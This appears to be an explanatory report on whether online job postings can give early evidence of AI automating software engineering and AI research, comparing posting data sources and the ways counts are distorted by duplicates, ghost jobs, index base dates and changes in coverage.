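# Online job postings as an early signal of AI automating software engineering and AI research

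## What a job posting records and what an early signal would be

Companies such as Lightcast, which gathers job advertisements from many websites, and Indeed, which runs its own job-search site, collect online postings daily and sort them by occupation. Economists use the counts to judge how many workers employers want, and of what kind. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some economists have also searched them for signs that AI is doing work that employers would otherwise have hired people to do. Software engineering is an obvious place to look. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) point out in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* that language models can write and explain code, suggest fixes and help with testing, and that junior developers do a lot of this work.

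Software engineering also matters to people who forecast AI progress. AI research automation means AI carrying out some or all of the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. It describes software engineering as a key component, since somebody has to write and debug the code for each experiment and spread the larger ones across many machines. It also describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software behind AI and the improved systems make further improvements. Progress would then speed up unless it was held back by a shortage of computing power or the difficulty of fitting AI into real organisations. Most existing data comes from capability tests. If employers already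 needed fewer software engineers because AI did the work, their hiring decisions would give forecasters another kind of evidence about one stage of that loop.

### One job, five counts

A hypothetical firm has 40 software developers, and one of them leaves on 27 February. On 16 March the firm advertises the job on its own website, and two job boards copy the advertisement. A candidate accepts on 24 April and starts on 11 May. Nobody remembers to take the advertisement down until 22 May.

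| | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| New postings during the month | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Postings open at month's end | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vacancies at month's end | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hires during the month | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Developers on the payroll at mid-month | 39 | 39 | 40 |

A vacancy is a position that an employer is actively trying to fill, whether or not it advertises online. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* counts a position as a job opening, its term for a vacancy, only if the specific position exists with work available, the job could start within 30days, and the employer is recruiting from outside. It doesn't count a position once the employer has hired someone for it, even if that person hasn't started, so a vacancy can disappear while its advertisement stays up. A hire is an addition to the payroll during the month. Headcount is the number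 of people on the payroll, and the Bureau counts anyone who received pay for any part of the pay period that includes the 12th of the month.

In this example one posting led to one hire, but the ratio can vary. A large company may publish a single advertisement for "software engineers" and hire twenty, or leave one up all year to collect applications for no particular job. Firms that recruit by word of mouth or at a job fair can have vacancies with no posting. A firm that advertises in October for graduates who will start the following summer has a posting but, under the 30-day rule, no official opening, which matters for anyone studying entry-level jobs. Anyone who doesn't recognise the two copies in the example will count three postings in March.

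The rows of the table also mix stocks, which are counts at one moment, with flows, which are totals over a period. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports openings as a stock, counted on the last business day of the month, and hires as a flow. Postings can be measured either way, as the number open on a given day or the number newly published in a month. When conditions are steady, the stock equals the flow multiplied by the average time a posting stays up. An employer that publishes ten postings a month and leaves each up for six weeks has 15 open at any time. If candidates become scarce and each posting stays up for three months, the employer has 30 open, even though it wants no more people than before.

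### Why postings could move first

An employer can stop advertising a job at almost no cost. Westby and colleagues argue that changing the requirements for new hires is likely to be quicker, cheaper and less disruptive than redesigning teams, changing who reports to whom or cutting staff, so a firm reacting to a new technology may change its postings before it reorganises or cuts staff. They cite earlier research showing that firms asked for more education and experience within the same occupations when labour markets were weak, and note that such changes may appear in advertisements before they affect employment totals.

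Suppose six of the firm's 40 developers leave in a normal year and the firm replaces each of them with one posting. If it decides that AI can do the work of those who leave, its new postings drop to zero at once, but after six months it still has 37 developers. Postings have then fallen by 100 percent, while headcount has fallen by only 7.5 percent, which could easily be mistaken for chance.

That magnification is useful, but it can also mislead. Postings would fall to zero whether the firm meant to shrink by a twentieth or by half, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to the number of jobs at stake. Postings can also fall when no jobs are lost. If the firm had been growing by four developers a year, it would have needed ten postings a year, six for replacements and four for growth. If it then stopped growing but kept all 40 developer jobs, postings would fall by 40 percent.

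### The official figures

Without job postings, anyone watching for this automation would depend on four surveys from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The closest in subject is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), a monthly sample of about 21,000 establishments. According to the BLS calendar, the July 2026 figures came out on 1 September and the October figures on 1 December, about a month after the end of the month they cover. The first estimates are provisional, and an annual revision can also change the last five years of data, according to the BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*.

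The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) does not break down openings by occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' overview of the survey lists only geography and industry as classifications, and the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions* states that the openings data "are not available by occupation". Industry depends on what an establishment produces rather than what each worker does, so an opening for a developer at a bank falls under finance and insurance, along with openings for tellers.

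Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that openings in the October JOLTS release rose by 214,000 over the month, with increases of 162,000 in finance and insurance and 108,000 in professional and business services. Irwin described these fields as seemingly among the most vulnerable to displacement by AI. That may be right, but JOLTS can't confirm it, because professional and business services is a very broad group that also includes temporary help agencies and waste management. The same published total could reflect either a rise or a fall in openings for software developers.

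The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes results from two more surveys together each month in *The Employment Situation* (2026). The November figures came out on 4 December, about three weeks after the week they describe, which makes this the fastest of the official sources. The payroll survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies and reports results by industry. The household survey covers about 60,000 households and can separate workers by age, sex and education. Both are imprecise for tracking a single occupation. According to the technical notes in the October edition, the smallest statistically significant monthly change in total employment is about 122,000 for the payroll survey and 650,000 for the household survey. The United States has roughly 1.7 million software developers on payrolls. If one in twenty lost their jobs in a single month, that would be about 84,000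 people, too few on their own to cause a statistically significant change in either total.

Figures published quickly are also less accurate. The Bureau first put the payroll gain for September 2026 at 29,000, raised it to 60,000 a month later and then cut it to 3,000. The Bureau has no household figures for October 2025 because a federal government shutdown stopped the collection.

The household survey distinguishes detailed occupations, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes those figures as yearly averages. *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* lists 2.33 million software developers in the labour force, 3.3 percent of them unemployed. For computer and information research scientists, the nearest official category to AI researchers, it lists a labour force of only 31,000 and gives no unemployment rate.

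The annual survey of employers gives the fullest account of occupations, covering about 830 of them, but it is also the slowest source. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), published on 15 May 2026, gives the number of software developers in May 2025 as 1,687,890. The household figure is much higher, partly because it includes the self-employed. Some of the survey responses are much more than a year old, because the Bureau pools six rounds to reach its sample of 1.1 million establishments. The oldest round is from November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. The Bureau updates each establishment's total employment to the latest two rounds but models the mix of occupations from all six. A sudden fall in the share of developers would therefore be diluted by answers from before it happened, and the Bureau warns that pooling limits the use of the data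 for tracking change over time.

No official source gives a monthly count of vacancies for software developers. Online job postings are the obvious candidate to fill that gap, because they can be counted daily and by job title.

### Substitution and complementarity

AI substitutes for workers when it does work that employers would otherwise have hired people to do, and complements them when it makes them more valuable, so that employers want more of them. *AI and jobs*, a review of the theory and evidence (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the difference with self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, and autopilots, which make pilots more valuable.

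A tool that makes developers more productive can complement them or replace some of them. If AI multiplies each developer's output by g, and the amount of software customers order grows by a factor of h, the number of developers needed is multiplied by h/g. Employment therefore rises only if orders grow faster than productivity. Suppose ten developers build everything a firm's customers want, and AI doubles what each can do. If orders stay the same, the firm needs five developers. If software becomes so much cheaper that customers order three times as much, it needs fifteen.

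Economists have learned a fair amount from experiments about how much AI raises productivity, but very little about how it changes a firm's orders. In their review, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found productivity gains of roughly 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. At 30 percent, a firm with unchanged orders would need 23 percent fewer people, but a trial that times people at their tasks can't show whether orders will change. They add that technology can also create new kinds of work, which no measurement of existing tasks would reveal.

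AI can substitute for some workers in an occupation and complement others. Westby and colleagues expect it to substitute for junior developers, whose tasks tend to be narrow, routine and easy to check, and to complement senior developers, who spend more of their time on system design, review and coordination. AI tools may well make each junior developer more productive, but firms may still want fewer of them. Westby and colleagues limit this prediction to the first years after ChatGPT's release, because over a longer period cheaper software may expand output and open new ways into the profession. The total number of software postings could therefore stay the same either because AI has no effect or because two large effects cancel out.

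### Three tests for an early signal

A measure built from job postings is worth watching only if it shows a change before the official data do. Part of that lead comes from faster publication. A count available within days will beat JOLTS by weeks and the annual occupational survey by a year, even if employers change their postings and their staff at the same time. The rest depends on employers changing their postings before their staff. The arguments above suggest they would, but only a comparison with payroll records can settle whether they do.

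The measure must also be sensitive, meaning that it changes when AI substitutes for workers. If our firm of 40 developers had planned to grow to 50, and then found that AI could handle the extra work, it would never write the ten advertisements. Nobody can count unwritten advertisements, so the firm would look like any other that had stopped growing. A count of all software postings would also miss firms replacing junior roles with senior ones, although a count split by seniority could catch it.

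The hardest test is specificity, meaning that the measure should change only in response to AI. Higher interest rates, the end of a hiring boom or a decision to move work abroad can all reduce postings. Rising job requirements are no more reliable as a sign of AI. In research cited by Westby and colleagues, employers demanded more experience when labour markets were weak and less when they tightened, years before chatbots could write code. Postings react quickly because employers can change them easily, so they also respond to anything else that affects an employer's plans.

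## Choosing a source of postings

Nobody has a complete list of the software jobs on offer, so every company that counts postings has to decide which websites to search, how to identify duplicates and when to treat an advertisement as closed. Different decisions can produce opposite trends. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) used data from TrueUp, which tracks openings at tech companies, and reported that open engineering roles grew by 29 percent during 2024. *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (Gergely) used data from Indeed and reported that US software postings fell by 8 percent in the year to February 2025.

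Both figures can be right, because TrueUp follows tech companies worldwide, while the Indeed figure covers developer postings from American employers of every kind, including banks and hospitals. Tech companies may have started recruiting again before other employers did. But a reader who saw only one of these numbers would think the matter was more settled than it was.

### What each source counts

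According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the company's economic research arm, Indeed's counts include jobs that employers advertise on its site and advertisements it gathers from employers' career pages and applicant tracking systems, the software that firms use to manage applications. Indeed hides postings it considers low quality and excludes them from its figures. When it finds the same job in several places, it shows the job once, but it does this to spare job seekers the repeats rather than to count jobs exactly.

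Some of the gaps in Indeed's coverage are in software. Gergely found 663 Microsoft jobs of all kinds on Indeed when Microsoft listed more than 1,000 with the word "software" in them, and had trouble finding startup jobs there. Because an index measures change, Indeed's would still rise and fall correctly if it always carried 60 percent of software postings and the missing ones followed the same trend. But if its share slipped from 60 percent to 54, the index would drop by a tenth with no change in the number of jobs on offer. Gergely suspected that software employers were gradually leaving Indeed, or blocking it from copying their pages, but still thought the index was right about the direction of change.

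Rules about what Indeed displays can also change its counts. In September 2023, a New York law began requiring employers to state pay in job advertisements. Indeed hid advertisements that didn't state pay, and its count for the state fell sharply. Indeed Hiring Lab did not adjust the series for the drop.

Indeed Hiring Lab compared its postings with government figures and found that the totals track official vacancies well in six countries, including the United States. The comparison is weaker evidence for software postings, because it used data from 2018 to 2022, before any of the changes this report is about, and its results by occupation are all for European countries. In five of them, the correlation between each occupation's share of postings and its share of new hires ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. In Spain it was only 0.53, partly because software development made up such a large share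 of online job ads.

Lightcast collects postings from a wider range of websites. It writes a program for each site, which visits regularly and copies the job advertisements. Published counts of these sites vary. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* gives over 220,000 "current and historical sources", while its *Job Postings* gives 65,000 websites. *Lightcast (formerly Burning Glass)*, an entry in a catalogue of datasets for economists, lists more than 160,000, and some research papers give 50,000. Much of the variation is probably because some counts include sites Lightcast no longer uses. Some of the lower figures may also be out of date, since two Lightcast pages describe its process in almost the same words, one with 65,000 sites and the other with 220,000.

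The number of sites is a poor guide to coverage because up to 80 percent of the advertisements Lightcast collects are duplicates. Its programs skip anything they have already copied from the same site. Lightcast then compares the job title, company and location of each new advertisement with those it found on other sites over the previous 60 days, and discards any that match. It would therefore count one job six times if an employer advertised it on different sites every day for a year. It may also count two separate openings for a "software engineer" at the same company in Seattle as one.

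Lightcast extracts more from the text of each posting than other sources do. It assigns the posting an occupation, using a hand-written rule where one fits and a machine-learning model otherwise, and records the pay offered and the skills, education and years of experience the employer asks for. Every month it recodes its entire archive with the latest version of its software. When it added "Generative AI Agents" to its list of skills in January 2025, for example, it could look for that skill in postings from earlier years. Recoding keeps old and new postings comparable, but the numbers for a given month may change depending on when they are downloaded, so a study that uses Lightcast should give its download date.

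LinkUp collects postings only from employers' own websites. This avoids most duplicates, because a firm rarely lists the same job twice on its own site. It also avoids the stale copies that job boards leave up after the firm removes the original. However, LinkUp misses small firms that advertise only on job boards.

TrueUp is narrower still, covering more than 9,000 tech companies, according to Rachitsky. These companies will probably adopt AI coding tools first, so a change might show up there early, but a fall in demand for developers at an insurance company wouldn't appear in its data. Because TrueUp counts openings worldwide, its total would stay the same if a job moved from Seattle to Bangalore, while a US index would fall.

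Revelio Labs collects postings from career pages, job boards and staffing firms. It also holds over 100 million professional profiles from sites such as LinkedIn, covering about 65 percent of the US workforce according to its *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025). Each employer has the same identifier in both datasets, so a researcher can check whether a firm that stopped advertising for developers later employed fewer of them.

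People are slow to update their profiles, especially after a layoff, so Revelio uses a model to predict the job changes that will appear once everyone has updated. Its headcounts for the latest months are therefore partly forecasts. Revelio also gives more weight to profiles from groups in which few workers have one. If only a quarter of the nurses in Vermont have a profile, each of those profiles counts as four nurses.

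Revelio counts a posting in every month it was open, even if only for a day. The developer job from the earlier example, advertised from 16 March to 22 May, would count in March, April and May, whereas a month-end count would include it only in March and April. This is one reason Revelio's totals are higher than those in JOLTS. The trends were much closer. Revelio Labs reported in August 2025 that both series had fallen by roughly 30 percent since January 2022.

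The five sources overlap a good deal. Revelio takes postings from Indeed, Indeed takes them from employers' websites, and Lightcast takes them from job boards and employers. If all five show the same fall in postings, that is weaker confirmation than five independent surveys would give.

### Matching the source to the question

| | Indeed | Lightcast | LinkUp | TrueUp | Revelio Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
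| Coverage | Postings visible on Indeed, many of them from employers' sites | Job boards and employers' sites | Employers' own sites | Over 9,000 tech companies worldwide | Career pages, job boards and staffing firms, plus profiles |
| Speed | Daily figures, released weekly | 36 hours for sites it visits daily; a few postings up to 14 days late | Daily | Daily | Monthly public statistics |
| Occupational detail | Broad categories, such as software development | Detailed occupations, job titles and skills | Detailed occupations | Job families, such as engineering or design | Broad groups in the public statistics, detailed codes underneath |
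| Access to text | None in the public files | Coded fields, with full text under some licences | Full text under licence | Advertisements readable on its job board | None in the public statistics |
| History | From February 2020 | From 2007 | From 2007 | At least from early 2023 | At least from January 2022 |
| Revisions | Whole history when the method changes | Whole archive coded again every month | Check when each employer joined the list | Check when each company joined the list | Past headcounts change as profiles come in |
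| Cost | Free | Paid licence | Paid licence | Proprietary; some summary figures public | Public statistics free, detailed data paid |

Indeed is the obvious choice for a weekly reading of demand for software developers. Its data are free, include a separate software category, and appear after a short delay. On 23 September 2026, *Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026) on FRED, the online database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, ran to 18 September. The public files don't break postings down by employer or seniority. They also start on 1 February 2020, so they can't show whether software postings were unusually high or low at that point.

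A study of experience requirements needs a source like Lightcast, which has a long history of postings and a field for years of experience. That field is blank when the posting doesn't give a number, and a search that filters by experience drops those postings. The researcher has to check whether the share of blanks changes over time, because a change in how firms write postings could be mistaken for a change in how much experience they want.

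LinkUp is the better starting point for studying single firms because every advertisement in it was posted by the firm itself. TrueUp is enough if the firms are all tech companies and the study only needs a count by job family. Revelio is worth its extra complications for studying whether a firm's postings and staffing changed together.

With any source, it matters which occupations a category covers, because headlines about "tech" postings often refer to a much broader group than software developers. The tech category in Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025) also includes helpdesk technicians and data scientists, and makes up 3.6 percent of all US postings on the site. In January 2026, software development postings were up 0.8 percent on the year, while data and analytics postings were down 10.1 percent and the two IT categories were down 13.5 and 14.3 percent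 (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). None of these four categories separates AI researchers from other workers.

### How Indeed builds its index

Indeed's public files give an index of software postings rather than the number of postings. Calculating the index takes four steps. The example below uses invented counts and a simplified version of Indeed's arithmetic.

1. Count the software postings visible on the site each day.
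2. Average each day's count with those of the six days before it. Suppose the result is 67,900.
3. Adjust for the season. If postings at this time of year usually run 3 percent below their normal level, divide by 0.97, which gives 70,000.
4. Divide by the figure for 1 February 2020 and multiply by 100. If that figure was 100,000, the index is 70, meaning that postings are 30 percent below their level on that date.

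The averaging removes the weekend dip in advertisements but adds a short delay. If postings fell by 7 percent overnight and stayed at that level, the index would be down by 1 percent on the first day and would take a week to show the whole fall.

The seasonal step is harder because it requires deciding what a usual year looks like, and Indeed has changed how it does this. The method it adopted in January 2021 took the seasonal pattern from 2017, 2018 and 2019, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Job Postings Through Jan 29* (2021). Indeed also "detrended" the pattern, removing the underlying growth over those years so that it wouldn't be mistaken for a seasonal rise. Indeed recalculated all its earlier figures with the new method and warned that they might differ significantly from those first published.

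In November 2024 Indeed replaced that method with one that the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, developed for daily data, and revised its past figures again. According to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Job Postings Tracker*, Indeed now projects the seasonal pattern for the latest year from the three years before. A pattern fixed in 2017–2019 would be wrong if firms had since changed the months in which they recruit. The newer method adapts to such changes, but if software employers cut back every autumn for three years, for whatever reason, it would start to treat the cut as normal and remove part of it from the adjusted figures.

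Many charts of the index come from FRED, whose notes still described the 2017–2019 method in September 2026. For the software series, the notes date that method to December 2022. Indeed Hiring Lab describes the change Indeed made that month as mainly one of presentation. Indeed replaced the percentage change since February 2020 with an index, so a 40 percent increase became 140. Indeed's own repository is therefore the better source for a method section. Its licence is also more generous, allowing reuse with a credit, whereas according to FRED's notes, users need to ask Indeed for permission.

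Indeed adjusts each series separately. It publishes both total postings and new postings, which it defines as those on the site for seven days or fewer. The headline index uses total postings, so it also rises when advertisements stay up longer.

### One index, several headlines

According to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, the software index rose from 66.04 on 7 February 2025 to 72.14 on 1 May 2026, an increase of 6.1 points, or 9.2 percent. That reversed less than a fifth of the decline between February 2020 and February 2025, and left the index about 28 percent below its February 2020 level of 100.

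The same reading looks far worse when compared with the 2022 peak, since 72.14 is about 68 percent below it. Gergely put the index at 65 in February 2025, with 3.5 times fewer postings than at the peak, which implies a peak of about 228. Gergely dates the peak to mid-2022, while the FRED Blog's *Was there a tech-hiring bubble?* dates it to late February. The earlier date fits better with Indeed Hiring Lab (2022), which reported that July that software postings were already falling but were still 96.4 percent above their pre-pandemic level.

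| Start date | Index at the start | Change to 1 May 2026 | A headline it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2020 | 100 | −28% | Software hiring still far below pre-pandemic level |
| Late February 2022 | about 228 | −68% | Two-thirds of software postings have vanished |
| 7 February 2025 | 66.04 | +9% | Software postings recover |
| 5 December 2025 | 67.42 | +7% | Software postings climb 7 percent in five months |
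| 27 February 2026 | 70.97 | +2% | Software recovery slows to a crawl |

All these headlines are arithmetically correct, but none is evidence for or against AI replacing developers, because a change since a given date doesn't show what caused it. The first two only seem to suggest that AI is replacing developers, and the next two that it isn't. Indeed chose 1 February 2020 as the base date because it came just before the pandemic, but demand for developers may not have been normal that week.

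Small changes in the start date also affect the measured recovery. By June 2026 the index was at about 72.5, or 27.5 percent below its February 2020 level. Indeed Hiring Lab reported this as a rise of almost 15 percent since 24 February 2025, a date it chose because Anthropic launched Claude Code that day. Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step software work by running tools itself. The reported rise implies that the index was at about 63 on the launch date. Seventeen days earlier it was at 66.04, and the rise from there to June 2026 is just under 10 percent. Postings were falling in February 2025, so a later start date in that month gives a larger recovery. Poleg's *Software development job postings vs. all jobs* extends the comparison to 14 August 2026, when the software index was still well below the index for all postings.

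The trend in other sources also depends on the starting date. In Rachitsky's November 2026 figures from TrueUp, open engineering roles were up 44 percent since January 2024 and 2.5 percent over the past year, but down since March.

A claim about postings is easier to trust if its author picked the start date for a stated reason before looking at the numbers, and if the conclusion still holds when that date is moved by a few months. The start and end values should also come from the same release of the data. Those in the table don't: FRED published the figure for 5 December 2025 within days, but the one for 7 February 2025 comes from its August 2026 release, and the estimate for the 2022 peak rests on an article from early 2025. The differences are probably too small to affect a fall of 68 percent but could matter for a rise of 2 percent. ALFRED, the St. Louis bank's archive of past data,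 has releases of the software series going back to February 2023, so readers can check how much a given day's figure has changed since Indeed first published it.

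## Cleaning the count

All five sources miscount software jobs, but an error distorts a trend only when the size of the error changes over time. The same applies to changes in Indeed's share of software postings.

Suppose employers have 10,000 software vacancies at both the start and the end of a year. At the start, the average vacancy appears online in 1.30 copies, so a raw count gives 13,000 postings. By the end, the average has fallen to 1.17 copies, perhaps because a job board has closed, and the count gives 11,700. Postings have fallen by 10 percent with no change in demand. That drop is about as large as the whole rise in Indeed's software index between February 2025 and May 2026. Anything else that changes the number of postings per vacancy distorts the count in the same way.

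### Copies of the same job

Copies arise when job boards republish each other's advertisements, and when an employer advertises one job in several places. Software employers have more reason than most to do the latter, since remote developers can live anywhere. LMI Institute's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity* describes a study by the economist Marissa Hashizume, who compared 11.5 million expired US postings with the job changes in the government's household survey for 2025. Computer and mathematical occupations made up 7 percent of the postings but only 4 percent of the job changes. The institute attributes much of this gap to remote work, because an employer may advertise a single software job in dozens of states. Part of the gap also arises because construction made up 6 percent of job changes but only 2 percent of postings, which raises the other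 occupations' shares of postings.

These copies inflate the software count by an amount that depends on employers' remote-work policies. An employer that called its developers back to one office would stop advertising in other states, and the count would fall even if the employer wanted to hire as many people as before. Lightcast's matching rule may not prevent this, because it treats advertisements for different locations as different jobs. A fall caused this way would be concentrated among employers that used to post identical text in many places. A researcher who has the text can count identical advertisements from the same employer once, regardless of location. That will merge some separate openings, so the trend is worth calculating both with and without this step.

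Vendors also improve their own matching, which changes past counts. After Lightcast introduced a new method for US postings in November 2023, its estimate of new postings rose 0.6 percent for 2021 and fell 1.2 percent for the first nine months of 2023. The revision made 2023 look about 1.8 percent weaker relative to 2021. That hardly matters for a decline of two-thirds, but it could account for most of a 2 or 3 percent change.

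Staffing agencies create duplicate postings that matching rules miss. If three agencies try to fill the same developer job at a bank, each advertises it under its own name, so the company field doesn't match. The Congressional Research Service briefing *“Ghost” Job Postings* (2025) says that agencies may invent openings to show employers that they can recruit talented people. Both practices inflate the count of software jobs. If the bank drops the agencies and recruits the developer itself, the count falls by two, even though the bank is still filling the same job.

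It is easy to spot when staffing agencies make up an unusually large share of the employers in a dataset, and researchers usually remove them. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026), a study of remote work and AI adoption, dropped staffing companies, internships and part-time jobs from Lightcast's data. For software, dropping agencies also removes some real demand for contract developers, and dropping internships removes part of the entry-level market that many studies of AI are about.

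### Ghost jobs

A ghost job is an advertisement for a position that doesn't exist or that the employer has no present plan to fill. Posting one can be free. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (Ng, 2024) cites an interview with Allison Giddens, whose aircraft parts company needed one hire. A recruitment site charged Giddens $400 a month for three listings, so the other two cost nothing extra. Employers may also want a pool of candidates in case somebody leaves. Tim Sackett, a recruiting veteran whom the human resources association SHRM quotes, doubts that recruiters post fake jobs. Sackett says the jobs are real when posted, but a manager later pauses or cancels hiring. Sackett concedes that company policy sometimes requires an advertisement when an internal candidate already has the job.

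No government publishes a ghost rate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the surveys behind the news coverage come from firms that market hiring services, and some have released too little about their methods for anyone to judge the results. Subtracting hires from openings in official data doesn't give the rate either, because openings are counted at one point in time and hires over a whole month. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Arizona senator warns ‘ghost jobs’ are warping labor data*, reported that US employers had 7.6 million openings in April 2026 and hired 5.1 million people, and concluded that about one in three advertised positions led to no hire. The figures would look almost the same if employers filled every opening but took a month and a half to do it, since 5.1 million × 1.5 is 7.65 million.

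Ng provides the best research estimate, that up to 21 percent of job advertisements may be ghosts. Ng collected 269,347 English-language reviews of job interviews at 1,199 companies, which candidates had posted on Glassdoor. Ng used ChatGPT to label some of the reviews by whether they pointed to a ghost job, then trained a smaller language model, BERT, on those labels to classify the rest. Ghost jobs were more common in specialised industries and larger firms, so the rate for software may be above average.

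These labels are guesses about what an employer intended. One of Ng's example reviews describes a slow process in which nobody tested the candidate or brought up pay, which might just mean that the company was badly run. The data also leave out people who applied and never got an interview, which is surely the most common experience with a ghost job. Still, Greenhouse, which sells hiring software and can see what employers do after posting a job, got a similar figure. Quartz reported that Greenhouse found no hiring activity for 18 to 22 percent of jobs. One in five is a reasonable guess for the share of ghost jobs in the labour market as a whole.

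It is much less clear whether the rate has changed. The main evidence for a rise is Revelio Labs' *Ghost Jobs* (2023), which matched US postings to jobs that started within six months at the same company, in the same role, seniority level and state. It found that hires per posting fell from 0.75 in 2018 to below 0.5 in 2023. Even if ghost jobs rose from none in 2018 to a fifth of postings in 2023, that would have lowered hires per posting only to 0.60. The rest of the fall must have other causes, such as a shortage of candidates, abandoned hiring plans or more copies of each advertisement. Revelio found some of the largest falls in construction and healthcare, where workers were scarce.

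Ng also reports an upward trend. But Mueller, Osterwalder and Zweimüller found that about 20 percent of the closed vacancies they studied in Austria had lapsed, and that lapses did not rise and fall with the economy, according to an abstract in the American Economic Association's *Hiring Difficulties, Recruitment Intensity, and the Dynamics of Vacancy* (2023). This is only indirect evidence, because lapsed vacancies include jobs that employers really tried to fill. None of these figures is specific to software, where the ghost rate could have risen or fallen since 2022.

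If ghost jobs rose from 20 to 25 percent of software postings while real vacancies stayed the same, the software count would grow by about 7 percent. A rise in ghost jobs would therefore hide part of a fall in demand for developers, and can't explain why software postings fell.

Ghost postings appear in the data as ads that stay open for months without a hire. A posting's age alone is weak evidence, as Ng points out, because the employer may be struggling to find good candidates. Matching postings to later hires is better, but a posting without a hire could still reflect a failed search. Fasken's *What Ontario Employers Need to Know About Job Posting Obligations for 2026* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that postings in Ontario must now disclose whether they are for an existing vacancy or for building a bank of candidates. Counting those statements in software postings would give a more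 direct measure of the monthly ghost rate, though only for employers that disclose truthfully.

### Permanent listings and multiple hires

Some employers leave one advertisement up all year for a role they are always trying to fill. It counts as an open posting every day, including in months when the employer hires nobody, so the count of open software postings falls less than demand does. A count of new postings includes the advertisement only once, unless the employer takes it down and reposts it. Lightcast provides both counts. When it has grouped several advertisements into one posting, it also limits that posting's life to 120 days, which should remove many of the oldest postings.

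If the counts of active and new listings diverge, that is a reason to look closer. In LinkUp's *Q3 2025 Economic Indicator Report* (2025), which covers all occupations, active listings fell 1.8 percent over the quarter while new ones rose 1.8 percent. The average listing lasted 46 days, 5.4 percent longer than before. If employers had only been leaving listings up longer, the active count should have risen. One explanation that fits all three numbers is that employers cleared out old listings. This would lower the active count and, if LinkUp measures duration when a listing closes, raise the average duration.

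A single posting can also stand for many jobs, which makes the count too low. Dalton, Kahn and Mueller matched postings from Lightcast, then called Burning Glass, to individual employers in the JOLTS survey. According to their abstract for the American Economic Association, establishments that posted at least one job online in a month had about 2.5 new openings, and the number of openings per posting rose sharply with an establishment's growth.

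Software postings may therefore have understated both the boom of 2021 and the slump after it. A fast-growing firm might hire ten developers through one advertisement, then use the same advertisement a year later to hire one. Its demand for new developers would have fallen by 90 percent with no change in its postings. A sign of this problem is that a firm's hiring swings far more than its advertising. Weighting each posting by the employer's growth would correct for some of this, but it requires employment records as well as postings.

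### Websites, platforms and jobs that nobody advertises

When a vendor adds a website to its list, its count of postings goes up, and when a website blocks the vendor's programs, the count goes down. Either change tends to appear as a jump on a single date, when many employers appear or disappear together. Following a fixed group of employers is one protection. For part of their analysis of Lightcast data in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith used only firms that appeared throughout the period. They wanted to separate existing firms from new ones, but the same method keeps newly added employers from inflating a trend. It also excludes every startup founded after the first year, which is a serious omission in software.

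Employers can change where they advertise even if the vendor's list stays the same. In the best-documented case, a count of online advertisements from more than 16,000 sources grew by only 9 percent over the three years to December 2015, although job openings in JOLTS grew by 48 percent. Cajner and Ratner (2016), in *A Cautionary Note on the Help Wanted Online Data*, noticed that Craigslist, one of the largest job boards, had started charging $25 for advertisements that used to be free, at different times in different cities. They compared cities before and after the change with cities where the price hadn't changed, allowing four months for employers to react.

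They estimated that, by the end of 2015, the price increases had lowered the total count by 12 percent and the count of new advertisements by 22 percent. The dataset also covered the other large boards, so it would probably have picked up advertisements that moved to them. Employers seem to have advertised less. The price changes accounted for only about a quarter of the gap with JOLTS, so the gap had other causes too. Counting only new postings avoids the permanently open ones, but it can make the count more sensitive to price changes.

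Software postings on Indeed could similarly fall if employers moved developer jobs to other sites, as Gergely suspected they had. Postings would then fall on Indeed but hold steady in a source that collects them differently. Dividing software postings by all postings on the same platform corrects for changes that affect every occupation equally, but not for changes that affect only technology employers.

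Many jobs never appear online. Cajner and Ratner cite research showing that 42 percent of hires are made at establishments that reported no vacancy at the start of the month. Work Shift's *Job Postings Aren't Jobs* treats a similar figure as a sign that employers rely heavily on recruiting without advertising, but some of those hires probably filled vacancies that opened and closed within the month.

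Coverage has also changed. Dalton, Kahn and Mueller found that postings rose from 22 percent of new openings in 2007 to 49 percent in 2020, so a raw count would have more than doubled with no increase in openings. Lightcast says its coverage since 2013 has averaged 99.1 percent of the jobs in JOLTS. Both figures could be correct. The economists compared postings with new openings, whereas Lightcast appears to compare monthly totals, which can agree even when extra postings for some jobs make up for missing postings for others.

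An OECD comparison, *How well do online job postings match national sources*, found that Lightcast's data matched official vacancy figures considerably more closely by region than by occupation or industry. Dodini and Smith list farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services among the jobs that Lightcast covers poorly. Software employers advertise online more than most, so the greater risk to the count now is that they'll stop. SHRM notes that the number of applications may be overwhelming recruiters. An overwhelmed employer could turn to referrals, and its software postings would fall while its hiring continued. Telling this apart from a real drop in hiring would require records of hires or payrolls.

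### When the title changes and the work doesn't

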